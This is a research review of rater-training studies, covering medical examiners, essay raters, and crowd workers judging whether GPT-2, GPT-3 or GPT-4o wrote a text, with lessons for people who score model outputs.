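Many of these studies were too small to be conclusive. Only two of the 14 research teams calculated in advance how many raters they would need, and one of those two recruited too few. In one small trial, researchers randomly assigned 24 Canadian surgeons to watch a seven-minute frame-of-reference video and 23 to receive no training. All 47 then used three scales to score ten videos of trainees stitching and tying a knot.

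| Agreement between surgeons (ICC) | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Mark on a 10 cm line | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Ten-item checklist | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Global rating scale | 0.71 | 0.61 |

Agreement was higher in the trained group on every scale, but the confidence intervals were wide and overlapped each time, so none of the differences was statistically significant. The video may still have helped, because the researchers estimated that an adequate test would have required each surgeon to score about 60 performances.

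The differences would also matter in practice if they were real. For exams with serious consequences, the usual target is an ICC of at least 0.8. With an ICC of 0.46 for one surgeon, a school would have to average the scores of five surgeons to reach that target, compared with two surgeons if the ICC were 0.71. The trial's results are consistent with a benefit of this size and also with no benefit.

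A second trial did not find that training improved agreement. At an American academic medical centre, researchers randomly assigned 31 doctors to an immediate or a delayed workshop that combined all four kinds of training. The doctors scored videotaped consultations at the start and again four weeks later. Agreement rose from 0.40 to 0.43 among those who had taken the workshop and from 0.43 to 0.53 among those still waiting for it, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.19). A trial this small could easily miss a modest benefit, but in this one the doctors still waiting improved more.

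Average scores rose by half a point in both groups. Given the intervals around the final averages, the workshop could still have raised or lowered scores by up to about half a point. But confidence rose from 3.8 to 4.4 on a six-point scale among the doctors who took the workshop, including 21 from outside the randomised trial. Raters may therefore feel better prepared without rating any better.

The same researchers also looked at how these doctors scored real consultations. The ICC was 0.18 in the year before the workshop and 0.34 in the year after. The randomised comparison is one reason to doubt that the workshop caused this rise. Another is that the typical error in a score was about the same in both years. The ICC also rises when the people being scored differ more, and if the error stayed exactly the same, this increase would mean that the variance between the trainees had more than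 doubled.

Before-and-after studies without a control group can show far larger gains. In *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument*, which tested a form for scoring doctors' teaching, the ICC rose from 0.04 to 0.64 after training. Explaining a new form may well help a lot when raters start with almost no agreement. But because the study had no untrained group, we can't tell how much of the rise came from the explanation and how much from using the form or scoring different performances.

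The largest trial, *Determining the influence of video-based benchmarking (VBB) on examiner variability* (Yeates, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), recruited 171 examiners from 12 British medical schools. The trained group scored videos of two student performances, one excellent and one borderline, in which the student discussed asthma treatment with a patient. After each video they saw an expert panel's score and reasons, and then they discussed the material for ten minutes. The training took about 35 minutes. Both groups then scored two new performances of the same task.

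Training had no significant effect on how much the examiners' scores varied overall. The researchers had planned for at least 64 examiners per group, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 30% reduction in variability. They would probably have detected a large benefit, but could have missed a 10% reduction.

Two narrower results were positive. Among examiners who had started out far from the group average, those with training were typically 3.0 points out of 27 away from it when they scored the borderline student, compared with 4.7 points in the control group. This is less likely to be a chance finding because a small pilot had suggested the effect and Yeates and colleagues had planned to test for it.

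Trained examiners were also more likely to fail a student whom the panel had judged a narrow fail (odds ratio 2.13, 95% interval 1.08 to 4.21). If half of the untrained examiners had failed the student, about 68% of the trained ones would have done so (95% interval 52% to 81%). Training seems to have helped with this decision, but the benefit could be anything from trivial to large.

Longer training has not reliably worked better. Thampy and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of clinical exams, including the trial with 171 examiners, and found no consistent relationship between the length of training and its results. In a 1980 experiment with 18 examiners, neither half an hour nor two and a half hours of training improved agreement two months later. In a 2023 study, physical therapists who took part in two 90-minute online discussions scored more accurately than a control group, and still did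 a month later, though those who were already accurate did not benefit.

Holmboe and colleagues tested the best-known long course, which lasted four days, in a randomised trial of doctors published in 2004. Accounts of its effects conflict. Vergis and colleagues, who call the trial the only high-quality study in their review, report that agreement improved for eight months. According to Yeates and colleagues, the course made examiners stricter but had little impact on the range of their scores. A more recent randomised trial, *Can Rater Training Improve the Quality and Accuracy of Workplace-Based Assessment* (2022), combined explanations of the criteria with frame-of-reference training. The training took six hours over three months, and Yeates and colleagues describe the resulting fall in variability as moderate.

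Several studies in Thampy and colleagues' review found that trained examiners gave lower marks, although others, including the surgeons' trial, found hardly any change. In one comparison, 21 doctors scored videos of 242 students. Those who had attended a 90-minute training session marked more strictly than the rest, but their marks were no closer to the expert panel's, so stricter marking is not evidence of greater accuracy.

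### Examiners of essays and speech

Language testers usually check separately whether raters rank performances in the same order and whether some raters are harsher than others. In *Effects of Rater Training on the Assessment of L2 English Oral Proficiency*, 11 primary school teachers scored students' spoken English before and after a training programme with individual feedback and group discussion of scores, making 220 assessments in all. After training, the teachers ranked the students more consistently but differed more in severity.

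These results are compatible. Suppose two teachers give the same average mark but rank ten students differently. After training, they agree on the ranking, but one now marks everyone a point lower. This helps if both teachers mark every student and only the ranking matters, but it can do harm if only one teacher marks each student and students need a fixed mark to pass. The study had no control group, so practice or chance could also explain either result.

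Weigle's 1998 study of essay raters found a better result for severity. Eight experienced raters and eight teaching assistants new to rating scored essays before and after training. At first the new raters varied more in severity and were less consistent. After training the two groups were similar, and the raters as a whole varied less in severity and were more consistent. But all the raters were trained and also scored real tests before the final round, so experience may explain some of the improvement. Lim's 2011 study followed 11 raters over months of scoring. Some new raters were too harsh, too lenient or inconsistent at first but corrected these problems as they worked.

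*Investigating the Impact of Rater Training on Rater Errors* (Sata and Karakaya, 2022) compared trained raters with a control group. Future English teachers scored 39 student essays on 15 criteria, and some of them then had training that combined warnings about rater errors with frame-of-reference exercises. The two groups made similar errors before the training. Afterwards, the trained group showed less severity and leniency error, less central tendency and less halo. Both groups had already spent three one-hour sessions learning about rubrics and how to apply this one, so the training appears to have had an effect beyond that of explaining the rubric.

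Sata and Karakaya started with 64 raters but analysed only 45. Seven missed the second round, and the researchers removed another 12 because their first scores did not fit the statistical model. The experiment therefore can't show whether training helps erratic raters, who may need it most or benefit from it least.

Training may also reduce the influence of a rater's own background. In *The effect of training and rater differences on oral proficiency assessment* (2019), 82 untrained people scored 112 recordings from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. About 20% of the variation in their scores was related to their backgrounds and attitudes, and whether they were native speakers was the best predictor. A brief online course greatly reduced this influence in a subgroup of unusually harsh or lenient raters. The benefit may be short-lived, and some of it may be regression to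 the mean, because the researchers chose people with extreme scores and extreme results tend to be less extreme the next time.

### Certifying essay raters

Large testing programmes check whether training has worked. New essay raters study the rubric and sample essays, practise on essays that experts have already scored, then take a certification test. One programme with a six-point scale requires raters to match the expert score exactly on at least 25 of 50 essays and to differ from it by more than one point on no more than two. Certified raters usually take a shorter test before every shift. Supervisors also slip essays with known scores into the normal work to catch raters whose standards have drifted.

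One experiment condensed this system into about half an hour. Forty-eight crowd workers were recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with no required qualifications, to score 20 essays from a college-level test. After each essay, they saw the correct score, based on the average of 16 experienced raters. They earned three points for an exact match and one point for a score that was one off, and needed 38 of 60 points to pass. Eighteen people passed, and 14 of them then scored 100 more essays without feedback.

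The experienced raters had scored thousands of essays over at least nine months, but the new ones came surprisingly close to them:

| | New raters | Experienced raters |
|---|---|---|
| Typical correlation with the reference scores | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Variation due to the essays | 62% | 64% |
| Variation due to differences in severity | 5% | 10% |
| Remaining variation | 34% | 27% |

The new raters differed less in severity but scored less consistently from one essay to the next. The comparison of correlations favours the experienced raters because their own scores made up the reference. The new raters did not appear to be simply rewarding length, since their scores correlated with it less closely than the experienced raters' scores did.

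It is less clear that the candidates learned much in half an hour. More than 60% of them failed, and those who earned the most points in training were also the most accurate later on. Both facts would make sense if the test had picked people who could already judge essays. The researcher's evidence for learning is an experiment from 1961, in which 53 untrained readers scored 300 essays on a nine-point scale and gave 94% of them at least seven different scores. In the new experiment, no essay received more than three different scores. But the earlier experiment used a longer scale and many more readers, who came from several professions with different views of good writing. An untrained group of crowd workers scoring the same 100 essays would have been a much better comparison.

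### What carries over to model outputs

Crowd workers who score model outputs are more like the students in the workplace experiments than like the surgeons. They often have little rating experience and no fixed professional standard to give up, which is a reason to expect training to help them more. Specialists hired to check medical or legal answers are more like the surgeons, so a short course may change their scores less.

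The effect of training also depends on the type of criterion. In *The role of training in student examiner rating performance*, a study in Singapore, 12 medical students acting as examiners attended a training session a month before a mock exam, and 23 did not. Everyone attended an hour-long calibration session on the day. According to Thampy and colleagues, the extra training made ratings more accurate for physical examinations but not for communication. A physical examination has steps that an examiner can tick off, while people can communicate well in many ways. By analogy, training may improve ratings of factual errors or broken instructions more than ratings of tone or helpfulness.

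Frame-of-reference training also requires a defensible target score, and experts may not agree on one. For the asthma exam, Yeates and colleagues convened 11 senior examiners, who scored the videos, discussed them and adjusted their scores. For one borderline performance, the panel's scores still ranged from 10 to 21 out of 27, and the target of 15 was an average. A panel judging which of two poems is better might be just as divided. Training raters to match the panel's average would make them agree more, but it could hide a real difference in taste.

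Exam standards are meant to last, so a testing programme can use the same rubric for years and train raters on a few essay questions before giving them new ones. Model outputs change much faster, and a response used as the example of a top score may look mediocre a year later. Trainers would then have to replace their examples and reconsider the target scores, and any comparison with older ratings would have to allow for the new standard.

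The format of the task also limits what training can achieve. People who watch a meeting or a consultation have to remember what happened, so training that improves memory can improve their scores, but someone rating a chatbot's answer can reread it. Training raters to be equally strict also has little value if they only choose the better of two answers, because a rater's strictness affects both answers about equally.

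The 45-minute protocol is short enough for most rating projects, and the older research gives no good reason to expect a full day to work better. It does suggest spending part of the time on borderline cases. In the asthma trial, the benefits appeared with the borderline student, and a rater of model outputs faces a similar decision when an answer is only just good enough to pass.

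## Do a few minutes of instructions or examples help crowd workers judge machine text?

Even the 45-minute course from the workplace experiments is too long for a task that pays a crowd worker a dollar or two. In the most direct test of whether brief training helps people judge machine text, Clark, August and colleagues (2021, *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*) tested three methods that take only a few minutes. Raters judged whether a person or a machine had written each passage. Without training they were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing, and the best training raised this to 55%.

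### Three short trainings

Clark and colleagues recruited raters in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk. All had completed more than 1,000 tasks, with over 95% of their work accepted. Each rater read five passages of one kind, either stories, local news articles or recipes. People had written about half of the passages, and GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, had written the rest. Most passages were just over 100 words long.

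Raters labeled the passage "definitely human-written", "possibly human-written", "possibly machine-generated" or "definitely machine-generated". They also explained their choice or suggested how to make the passage more human-like. The researchers based accuracy only on whether the rater chose human or machine.

In the first run, 390 raters judged GPT-3's text without training, and another 390 judged text from its predecessor, GPT-2. The researchers then repeated the GPT-3 task with new raters, who first received one of three trainings:

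- *Instructions* told raters to look for repetition, inaccuracies and contradictions. They also warned that grammar, spelling and style could be misleading.
- *Examples* consisted of three practice texts. After each guess, raters saw the correct answer and a short explanation, for instance that a machine's story was repetitive and didn't seem to go anywhere.
- *Comparison* showed each practice text next to one from the opposite source that began with the same prompt. Raters picked the machine's text, then saw the answer and the same explanation.

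Each training had 390 raters, 130 for each kind of text. The researchers set pay at about $10 an hour, so the extra 50 cents for the examples corresponds to about three minutes of work, and the extra dollar for the comparison to about six. They paid nothing extra for reading the instructions. Nobody had to pass a test at the end, so any improvement could not have come from screening out weak raters.

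### Accuracy and agreement

| Average over stories, news and recipes | No training | Instructions | Examples | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per rater | $1.25 | $1.25 | $1.75 | $2.25 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 52% | 55% | 53% |
| Machine texts that raters recognised | 36% | 39% | 50% | 50% |
| "Human" verdicts | 65% | 63% | 56% | 52% |
| "Definitely" verdicts | 50% | 49% | 65% | 53% |
| Krippendorff's alpha (lowest to highest) | 0.00–0.05 | 0.05–0.11 | 0.05–0.06 | 0.06–0.08 |

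Only the examples made raters significantly more accurate overall. Accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points, so the average rater got about 2.8 of the five passages right instead of 2.5. The gain was largest for stories (8.6 points), smaller for recipes (6.2) and smallest for news (1.9). Clark and colleagues suggest that the examples may have corrected a belief that machines can't write creatively.

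Untrained raters were right 58% of the time with GPT-2's text, 8 points more than with GPT-3's. Practice on three texts therefore raised accuracy on GPT-3's text by about two-thirds of that difference.

Adding examples raised the cost per rater by 40%. Spending that money on more untrained raters would not have helped with this task, because a majority vote among people who are guessing is no more accurate than a single guess. Even with training, a small panel is unreliable. If three raters are each right 55% of the time and make their errors independently, their majority verdict is right about 57% of the time.

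Agreement between raters stayed close to chance under every type of training. The highest alpha, 0.11, came from raters who read instructions before judging stories, but their accuracy was 50%. Raters who saw examples judged 57% of the stories correctly with an alpha of only 0.06, so a researcher who chose the training for stories by agreement alone would have picked a less accurate one.

### Fewer "human" verdicts and more confidence

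Without training, raters attributed 65% of the passages to people, although people had written only about half. Training with examples reduced this share by 9 percentage points, and training with a comparison reduced it by 12. Both reduced the bias toward answering "human", but that does not necessarily make raters better at telling the two kinds of text apart. A rater who answers "machine" more often, at random, will catch more machine texts but also mislabel more human ones.

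Looking at human and machine texts individually separates the two effects. After the examples, raters recognised 14 percentage points more of the machine texts. The published figures imply that they recognised about 61% of the human texts, compared with about 64% without training. The gain was much larger than the loss, so they had probably learned something about the difference between human and machine texts. The comparison group recognised about 15 points more of the machine texts but about 8 points fewer of the human ones, so much of its change was a shift towards answering "machine". Anchoring on the practice texts could also produce such a shift.

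With the examples, the share of "definitely" verdicts rose by 14 percentage points, about two and a half times the gain in accuracy. Clark and colleagues don't report how accurate these confident verdicts were. If they were as accurate as the others, verdicts that were both confident and wrong rose from about 25% to 29% of the total.

Even before training, raters' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Untrained raters gave "definitely" ratings about half the time for both GPT-2 and GPT-3, though they did better than chance only with GPT-2. A project that gives more weight to confident ratings should check whether confident raters are right more often, especially after training them.

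### What raters looked at

To see how raters made their decisions, Clark and colleagues sorted 300 comments into three groups, with half the comments from untrained raters and half from raters who had seen the examples. The first group was about *form*, such as grammar, spelling and style. The second was about *content*, or the text's meaning, such as whether a recipe made sense. The third expressed beliefs about what machines can do, for example that a computer can't write about love.

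| Share of the reasons given | No training | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Form | 47% | 33% |
| Content | 25% | 50% |
| Beliefs about machines | 28% | 18% |

Untrained raters often drew opposite conclusions from the same feature. Some thought good grammar was a sign of a human author, while others thought it was a sign of a machine. The examples directed raters' attention to the meaning of the text, where GPT-3 was more likely to make mistakes.

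Some raters may just have repeated the explanations they had read a few minutes earlier. The form of the question could also have affected the comments. Raters who chose "definitely human-written" had to say why, while everyone else had to say what they would change. If training altered how many people answered each question, it would also alter the mix of comments.

Separate evidence suggests that content is the better guide. In *Real or Fake Text?*, Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2023) asked students to find where a passage changed from human to machine writing, and gave them up to five points per passage. Students averaged 2.6 points when they cited a lack of common sense and 1.8 when they cited grammar. Most of the passages came from GPT-2, so the result may not hold for later models.

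### Why the abstract reports no significant improvement

Clark and colleagues write in their abstract that accuracy rose to as much as 55% but "did not significantly improve across the three domains". This is compatible with the significant result for the examples, because the abstract is about whether training helped reliably in each of the three kinds of text, while the result for the examples combines all of them.

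Both can be true because the number of raters differs. By a rough calculation, if all raters were guessing, the averages of two groups of 390 would typically differ by 1.6 points, and those of two groups of 130 by nearly 3. A gain of 5.6 points is about three and a half times the first figure but only twice the second. Clark and colleagues were making many comparisons, so they set a strict threshold (p < 0.00333), which requires a gain of about three times the typical chance difference, and even the gain for stories did not reach it.

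The experiment was too small to settle whether examples help with recipes or news. It was also too small to show that examples are better than comparisons, since the two trainings differed by only about 2 points. The same rough calculation gives a 95% interval of about 2 to 9 points for the overall gain from examples.

Later researchers have described the result differently. In *Does Human Collaboration Enhance the Accuracy of Identifying LLM-Generated Deepfake Texts?*, Uchendu, Lee and colleagues (2023) count this training among the methods that brought no significant improvement, yet they used a version of it because it had worked best. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in book reviews, cites Clark and colleagues as evidence that training raises accuracy only to about 55%. That is fair for training with three practice texts, but it is little evidence about the limits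 of training in general, because no rater in the experiment trained for more than a few minutes.

### Did the examples cause the gain?

The untrained group took part in an earlier run, and Clark and colleagues don't describe randomly assigning workers to the untrained and trained groups. Nobody could take part twice, so the later runs had to use workers who had missed the first one and who may have differed in ability or experience. The higher payment for the examples could also have attracted different people.

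The instructions group also came from the later run, but its raters gave almost the same share of "human" and "definitely" verdicts as the untrained group. This suggests that the examples are the most likely cause of the change in verdicts, rather than later workers being more suspicious or more confident. The evidence is weaker for accuracy, because the examples group scored only about 3 points higher than the instructions group, and part of that difference could easily be chance.

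Exclusions may also have affected the comparison. Across both runs, the researchers rejected 445 people, or 18.6% of the total, mainly for explanations that were copied, vague or inconsistent with the verdict. They don't report how many came from each group. If a longer task drove away careless workers or led to more rejections, the remaining raters would look better even if they had learned nothing.

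A fourth training asked raters to rewrite machine text to make it sound more human. Fewer than 30% of the workers stayed, and the researchers rejected more than half of the work, so they dropped the condition. Training that asks more of raters may need better pay or raters who commit for longer.

### Similar trainings before and since

Clark and colleagues took their rating scale from an earlier study of GPT-2, *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2019). Ippolito's team first hired crowd workers, who were right about 50% of the time even with the longest passages. The team then walked a group of university students through ten examples, and these students were right more than 70% of the time. The students were also less biased toward calling text human, with 52% of their "definitely" verdicts going to a human author,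 compared with over 70% of the crowd workers'.

The 20-point gap is far larger than the gain from three examples. But students and crowd workers may differ in ways other than training, such as how carefully they read, and Ippolito and colleagues tested no untrained students. Clark and colleagues compared crowd workers with each other, which is one reason to trust their smaller figure more as an estimate of the effect of training.

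Uchendu and colleagues reduced the training with examples to a single practice article, on which crowd workers had unlimited guesses. The workers then tried to identify which of three paragraphs GPT-2 had written, and were right 45% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Since every worker had the training, the result doesn't show whether it helped.

In their study of mixed passages, Dugan and colleagues compared two sections of a university course on artificial intelligence. One section received basic instructions and a fixed amount of course credit. The other received a detailed guide with annotated examples and common pitfalls, and its students earned credit based on their scores. Both sections saw the right answer after every round, but only the second improved over time. In a survey afterwards, having read the guide was the best predictor of a student's score.

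The guide may have helped students learn from their mistakes, but the incentive to score well may have helped too. Students who choose to read a guide are probably also more diligent in other ways. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed to give some students only the guide and others only the incentive.

English teachers also improved in *ArguGPT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The 43 participants, all teachers or teaching assistants in China, judged ten essays, saw the correct answers, wrote down what they had noticed, and then judged ten more. Accuracy rose from 61.6% to 67.7%, and they got better at recognising both human and machine essays. However, the study had no control group, and with 430 judgements per round, chance alone would typically produce a difference about half as large.

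In that study, grammatical mistakes were a useful sign of a human author because learners of English had written the human essays. Clark and colleagues had instructed raters not to rely on grammar. Each piece of advice made sense for its own texts, but raters trained on one set could easily have done worse on the other.

None of these studies repeats the three trainings alongside a randomly assigned untrained group. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) assigned people at random, but to test feedback after every trial. A randomised experiment with images gives some idea of what longer training might do. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) gave 32 analysts a 30-minute course on spotting AI-generated pictures, which raised their accuracy by 9 points.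 Most of the gain came from recognising real pictures as real, whereas the crowd workers had mainly improved on machine texts. Images offer different clues from text, so longer training on text may not produce a gain of the same size.

### Newer models and more experienced readers

GPT-3 is now very old, and raters in 2026 have had years to get used to machine writing. Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, collected judgements from 214 people on 500 texts in ten genres, half of them written by language models. Accuracy was about 59% and varied with the genre and the model, and raters had a slight tendency to answer "human". The abstract mentions no training, so this is probably a reasonable baseline for untrained raters.

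That baseline is higher than the 55% that crowd workers reached after training in 2021, but the participants, genres and texts were all different, so the comparison doesn't show that current models are easier to detect. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) found no significant difference between people's scores for human and machine news articles, even when a small model had written the machine articles. A new experiment on training would need its own untrained group, because no single baseline applies to every kind of text.

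Simply doing the task seems to teach people little. Participants in *TURING* made more than 40 judgements each on average, but Kalashnikova and colleagues call the learning effect of 0.1–0.2% practically negligible. In *Can Humans Tell?*, accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 judgements and declined after about 30, when people increasingly answered "fake". A long practice round could therefore tire raters before the real task begins.

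Longer experience with language models may help much more. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), five experts with no additional training judged 60 articles with high accuracy, while non-experts performed at about chance level. Five people are too few to establish how common this ability is, but their results show that the texts contained clues that other readers missed.

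### From detecting machines to rating quality

The accuracy figures don't apply directly to raters who judge quality. No training can help raters detect a machine text that perfectly imitates human writing, but they can still judge whether it is clear, correct or useful. Raters who can't tell GPT-3's recipes from human ones may still be able to notice that a recipe leaves out a step.

The shift in attention is more likely to carry over to quality ratings. Clark and colleagues argue that fluent text encourages superficial reading, and people who rate quality may also reward good grammar and overlook a contradiction. They recommend that researchers who have to use small batches of crowd work train raters with examples. They would prefer evaluations that give people a reason to read closely, such as judging whether a model's advice is useful.

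The effect of training would also be harder to interpret for quality ratings, which have no known right answer. If raters gave chatbot answers lower scores after seeing three examples, it would be hard to tell from the scores whether they had found real faults or just become more critical. An experiment could separate the two by including answers with planted faults along with the same answers without them.

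## Does practice with feedback teach raters more than explanation does?

Clark and colleagues' most successful training gave crowd workers practice texts, correct answers and explanations together, so their experiment can't show which of these helped. Studies that test them separately suggest that raters learn more from finding out whether their own judgements were right than from having the task explained. But feedback made no difference in one large experiment, and many quality ratings have no firm answer to give as feedback.

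### Feedback without explanation

Milička and colleagues gave Czech readers feedback but no advice on what to look for. The 254 participants, who were mostly university-educated and 24 years old on average, each read 17 pairs of texts and picked the human-written text in each pair. The researchers took texts from a Czech corpus that includes blogs, fiction and transcribed speech. They gave the first 500 words of each text to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to continue in the same style. Each pair contained about 100 words from the model's continuation and about 100 from the real one, so the two texts usually had similar subjects and styles.

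Readers also chose the text that was easier to read and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups. One group saw after every pair whether the answer was right and where each text came from. The other group saw its results only at the end. The researchers used three extra pairs, left out of the scores, to check attention and excluded 33 people who failed.

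| | Feedback after each pair | Feedback only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.1% | 55.4% |
| 95% interval for accuracy | 62.4% to 67.8% | 52.0% to 58.7% |
| Change in log odds of a right answer with each further pair | +0.053 | −0.012 |
| Change in log odds with each extra point of confidence | +0.089 | −0.137 |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 4.3 |

Feedback raised the Czech readers' accuracy by almost 10 percentage points, more than the 5.6 points that three explained examples added in Clark and colleagues' experiment. The two figures are hard to compare because the Czech readers had two texts side by side, which makes the task easier, and they judged a different model in a different language.

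### How much readers improved from pair to pair

The third row of the table shows how quickly each group learned. The odds of a right answer are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that number. With feedback, the log odds rose by 0.053 per pair. Suppose a reader starts with an accuracy of 55%, about the same as the group without feedback. After 16 further pairs, the log odds are:

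ln(0.55 / 0.45) + 16 × 0.053 = 0.20 + 0.85 = 1.05

This corresponds to 74% accuracy on the last pair. The 95% interval for the coefficient is 0.027 to 0.079, which would put the final accuracy between 65% and 81%. A reader who improved steadily from 55% to 74% would average about 65% over the session, which is close to what the feedback group scored.

The calculation assumes that raters learn the same amount from every pair, but the group's scores rose and fell from pair to pair, and Milička and colleagues warn that a steep rise at the beginning may be noise. The feedback group was consistently ahead only in the second half. Another 16 pairs at the same rate would bring accuracy to 87%, but learning usually slows, and nobody in the experiment practised that long.

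Readers who judged 17 pairs improved measurably only if they were told which answers were right. The coefficient for readers without this feedback was −0.012, with an interval from −0.034 to 0.010, which doesn't overlap with the interval for the feedback group. Getting used to the task therefore can't explain the difference between the groups.

The readers learned during the scored task, so the experiment supports longer practice rounds only indirectly. In a practice round, feedback stops before the real work begins, and Milička and colleagues didn't test whether readers could stay accurate without it. Feedback might also have helped by keeping people interested, in which case the benefit could fade as soon as the feedback stopped. A direct test would give two groups the same practice items, one with feedback and one without, and then have both judge new items without feedback.

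If raters' accuracy rises from 55% to 74% during a session, their early judgements are less reliable than their late ones. A researcher who showed one model's outputs first and another's afterwards would therefore have less reliable ratings for the first model. Showing the outputs in random order avoids this bias, as does treating the early judgements as practice and discarding them.

GPT-4o generated all of the machine texts, with one prompt and the least random setting. The readers may have learned its habits in Czech rather than anything that would help them with another model. Raters who practise on one system's outputs and then score several systems could have the same problem, so practice items should come from all the systems in the comparison.

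### What the feedback corrected

At first, the readers tended to assume that the easier text was the human one, but they found the machine's text easier to read in about 70% of pairs. Without feedback, the odds of a right answer were 7.9 times as high when the human text seemed easier to read as when the machine's did. With feedback, they were 3.4 times as high, so the readers had learned to rely less on this cue but still used it.

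Readers without feedback also seemed to expect machine text to be formal, static and tightly connected. They were more accurate when the machine's text fit this description. In the feedback group, these features made little difference to accuracy.

Several people in the group without feedback were wrong most of the time. Someone who picks the wrong text in 14 of 17 pairs can evidently tell the two kinds of text apart but has swapped the labels. Feedback can correct this quickly without teaching the person to notice anything new. Nobody in the feedback group was wrong so consistently, presumably because people dropped a bad strategy after a few corrections.

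Something similar can happen when people rate quality. Two raters may both notice that one answer is much longer than another, but one counts the length as a merit and the other as a fault. Since both already notice length, they only need to learn how to score it under the rubric, and a sentence of explanation could teach them that faster than a series of corrected judgements.

Feedback also changed the relationship between readers' confidence and their accuracy. Without feedback, each extra point of confidence went with a 13% fall in the odds of being right, and people who were completely certain were right less than half the time. Giving extra weight to their confident verdicts would have made a project's results worse. With feedback, the odds rose by 9% per point, but the interval runs from a 1% fall to a 21% rise. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that feedback removed the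 harmful overconfidence, but weaker evidence that it made confidence a useful guide. Average confidence was nearly the same in both groups, whereas Clark and colleagues' examples made people much more certain.

In this sample, people who often used language models did no better than those who rarely used them, so everyday use of AI did not replace feedback. The few experts in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, however, needed no feedback.

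### Why feedback failed with online profiles

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, had much less success with feedback. They asked 1,000 people in the United States to judge whether a person or a version of GPT-3 had written each of 12 profiles of the kind freelancers post to find work. People had written about half of the profiles. Half of the participants learned after each answer whether it was correct. Their accuracy was 51.2%, and the researchers found no difference between them and the participants who received no feedback.

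The experiment was large enough to detect a substantial gain. About 500 people with feedback made about 6,000 judgements, so by a rough calculation the true accuracy is within about 1.3 percentage points of 51.2%. The session was shorter than the Czech one, but that can't fully explain the difference in results. If these participants had started at 50% and improved as quickly as the Czech readers, they would have averaged about 57% over 12 profiles.

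The task was probably harder to learn from because participants saw one profile at a time, rather than two continuations of the same text. They couldn't compare how a person and the machine handled the same material, so they didn't know whether an odd sentence reflected the author, the profession or the machine. Jakesch and colleagues had also trained their model further on more than 37,000 real profiles from the same website, so it had learned to imitate the text that participants were comparing it with.

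Useful clues were rare. The researchers had other crowd workers check the profiles from all their main experiments, which also covered dating and home rental sites. These workers called 13.6% of the machine profiles nonsensical, compared with 9.6% of the human ones. At those rates, a participant who reads six profiles of each kind will see, on average, 0.8 nonsensical machine profiles and 0.6 nonsensical human ones, which is too few to learn that nonsense is a sign of a machine.

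Explanation should have an advantage here, because a trainer who has studied thousands of profiles can tell raters about a clue they would rarely see while practising. Jakesch and colleagues estimated that people could have reached 58.8% accuracy by relying only on nonsense and repetition. But Clark and colleagues warned raters about repetition and contradictions in their instructions, and those raters were right only 52% of the time. People may need both to be told about a clue and to practise finding it.

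### Students who played for course credit

In the same project, Jakesch and colleagues offered some people who judged dating profiles a $3 bonus for getting at least nine of 12 right, but this didn't improve their accuracy either. Money alone can't help people who don't know what to look for, but an incentive might still encourage them to use feedback and guidance better.

Some evidence comes from "Real or Fake Text?", a web game that Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2020) introduced in *RoFT*. Players read a passage one sentence at a time and say when they think a machine has taken over from the human author. The game then reveals the source of every sentence. Players earn five points for choosing the first machine-written sentence, one point fewer for each sentence they are late, and nothing for guessing too early.

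In the later study of two course sections, Dugan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between rounds played and score among the students who had the detailed guide and earned credit for points. Among the other students, who got feedback without the guide or the credit, playing more rounds was not associated with higher scores (a correlation of −0.06).

| | Basic instructions, fixed credit | Detailed guide, credit for points |
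|---|---|---|
| Students | 141 | 102 |
| Average rounds per student in the analysis | 46 | 148 |
| Average points per round | 1.97 | 2.13 |
| Time per sentence | 5.7 seconds | 6.4 seconds |

The students with the guide also practised much more. The first section had to play for only 30 minutes, while students in the second needed 500 points for full credit, or about 235 rounds at their average score. They also took slightly longer over each sentence. Their improvement may have come partly from this extra practice. The apparent improvement could also come partly from weaker students stopping earlier, which would raise the average score in later rounds even if no individual student had improved.

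The gap between the sections was only 0.17 points per round. Random guessing would earn 1.31 points, and raters averaged only 2.75 even on check passages that switched to a completely different news article halfway through. Compared with this narrow range of realistic scores, the gap is modest but noticeable.

Some students also learned to exploit the points system. A late guess could still earn points but an early one earned none, so students could score higher by waiting. Those who called the whole passage human also saved time, because they didn't have to give a reason. The researchers removed every run of five or more identical guesses, which affected 61 of 241 players. But a student who waited slightly longer before each guess would have stayed in the data and scored higher without getting better at detecting machine text. A project that pays trainee raters for matching the reference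 scores has the same weakness. If most of the reference scores are 3 out of 5, a rater can earn well by giving nearly everything a 3.

### Separating explanation, practice and feedback

Older research on performance appraisal comes closest to a direct comparison of the three components. Experiments on frame-of-reference training have often compared the full training with a control group that received little preparation. McCusker and Hauenstein (2017), in *Rater training*, argued that such weak control groups make it too easy to find a benefit. They designed a more demanding control group and tested the components separately.

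Repeated practice ratings made people more accurate, and feedback on those ratings increased the effect. The explanation given in training made raters agree more with one another but no more accurate than the control group. This suggests that much of the benefit in earlier experiments may have come from practice and feedback rather than the trainer's explanation of the standard. Most projects that score model outputs report agreement but not accuracy, so if they got this result, they would conclude that the explanation had worked.

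An earlier Virginia Tech thesis, *Differentiating Rater Accuracy Training Programs* (2000), reports a similar result. One of its control groups received numerical feedback on accuracy but no training lecture, and there was evidence that the feedback alone improved some types of accuracy.

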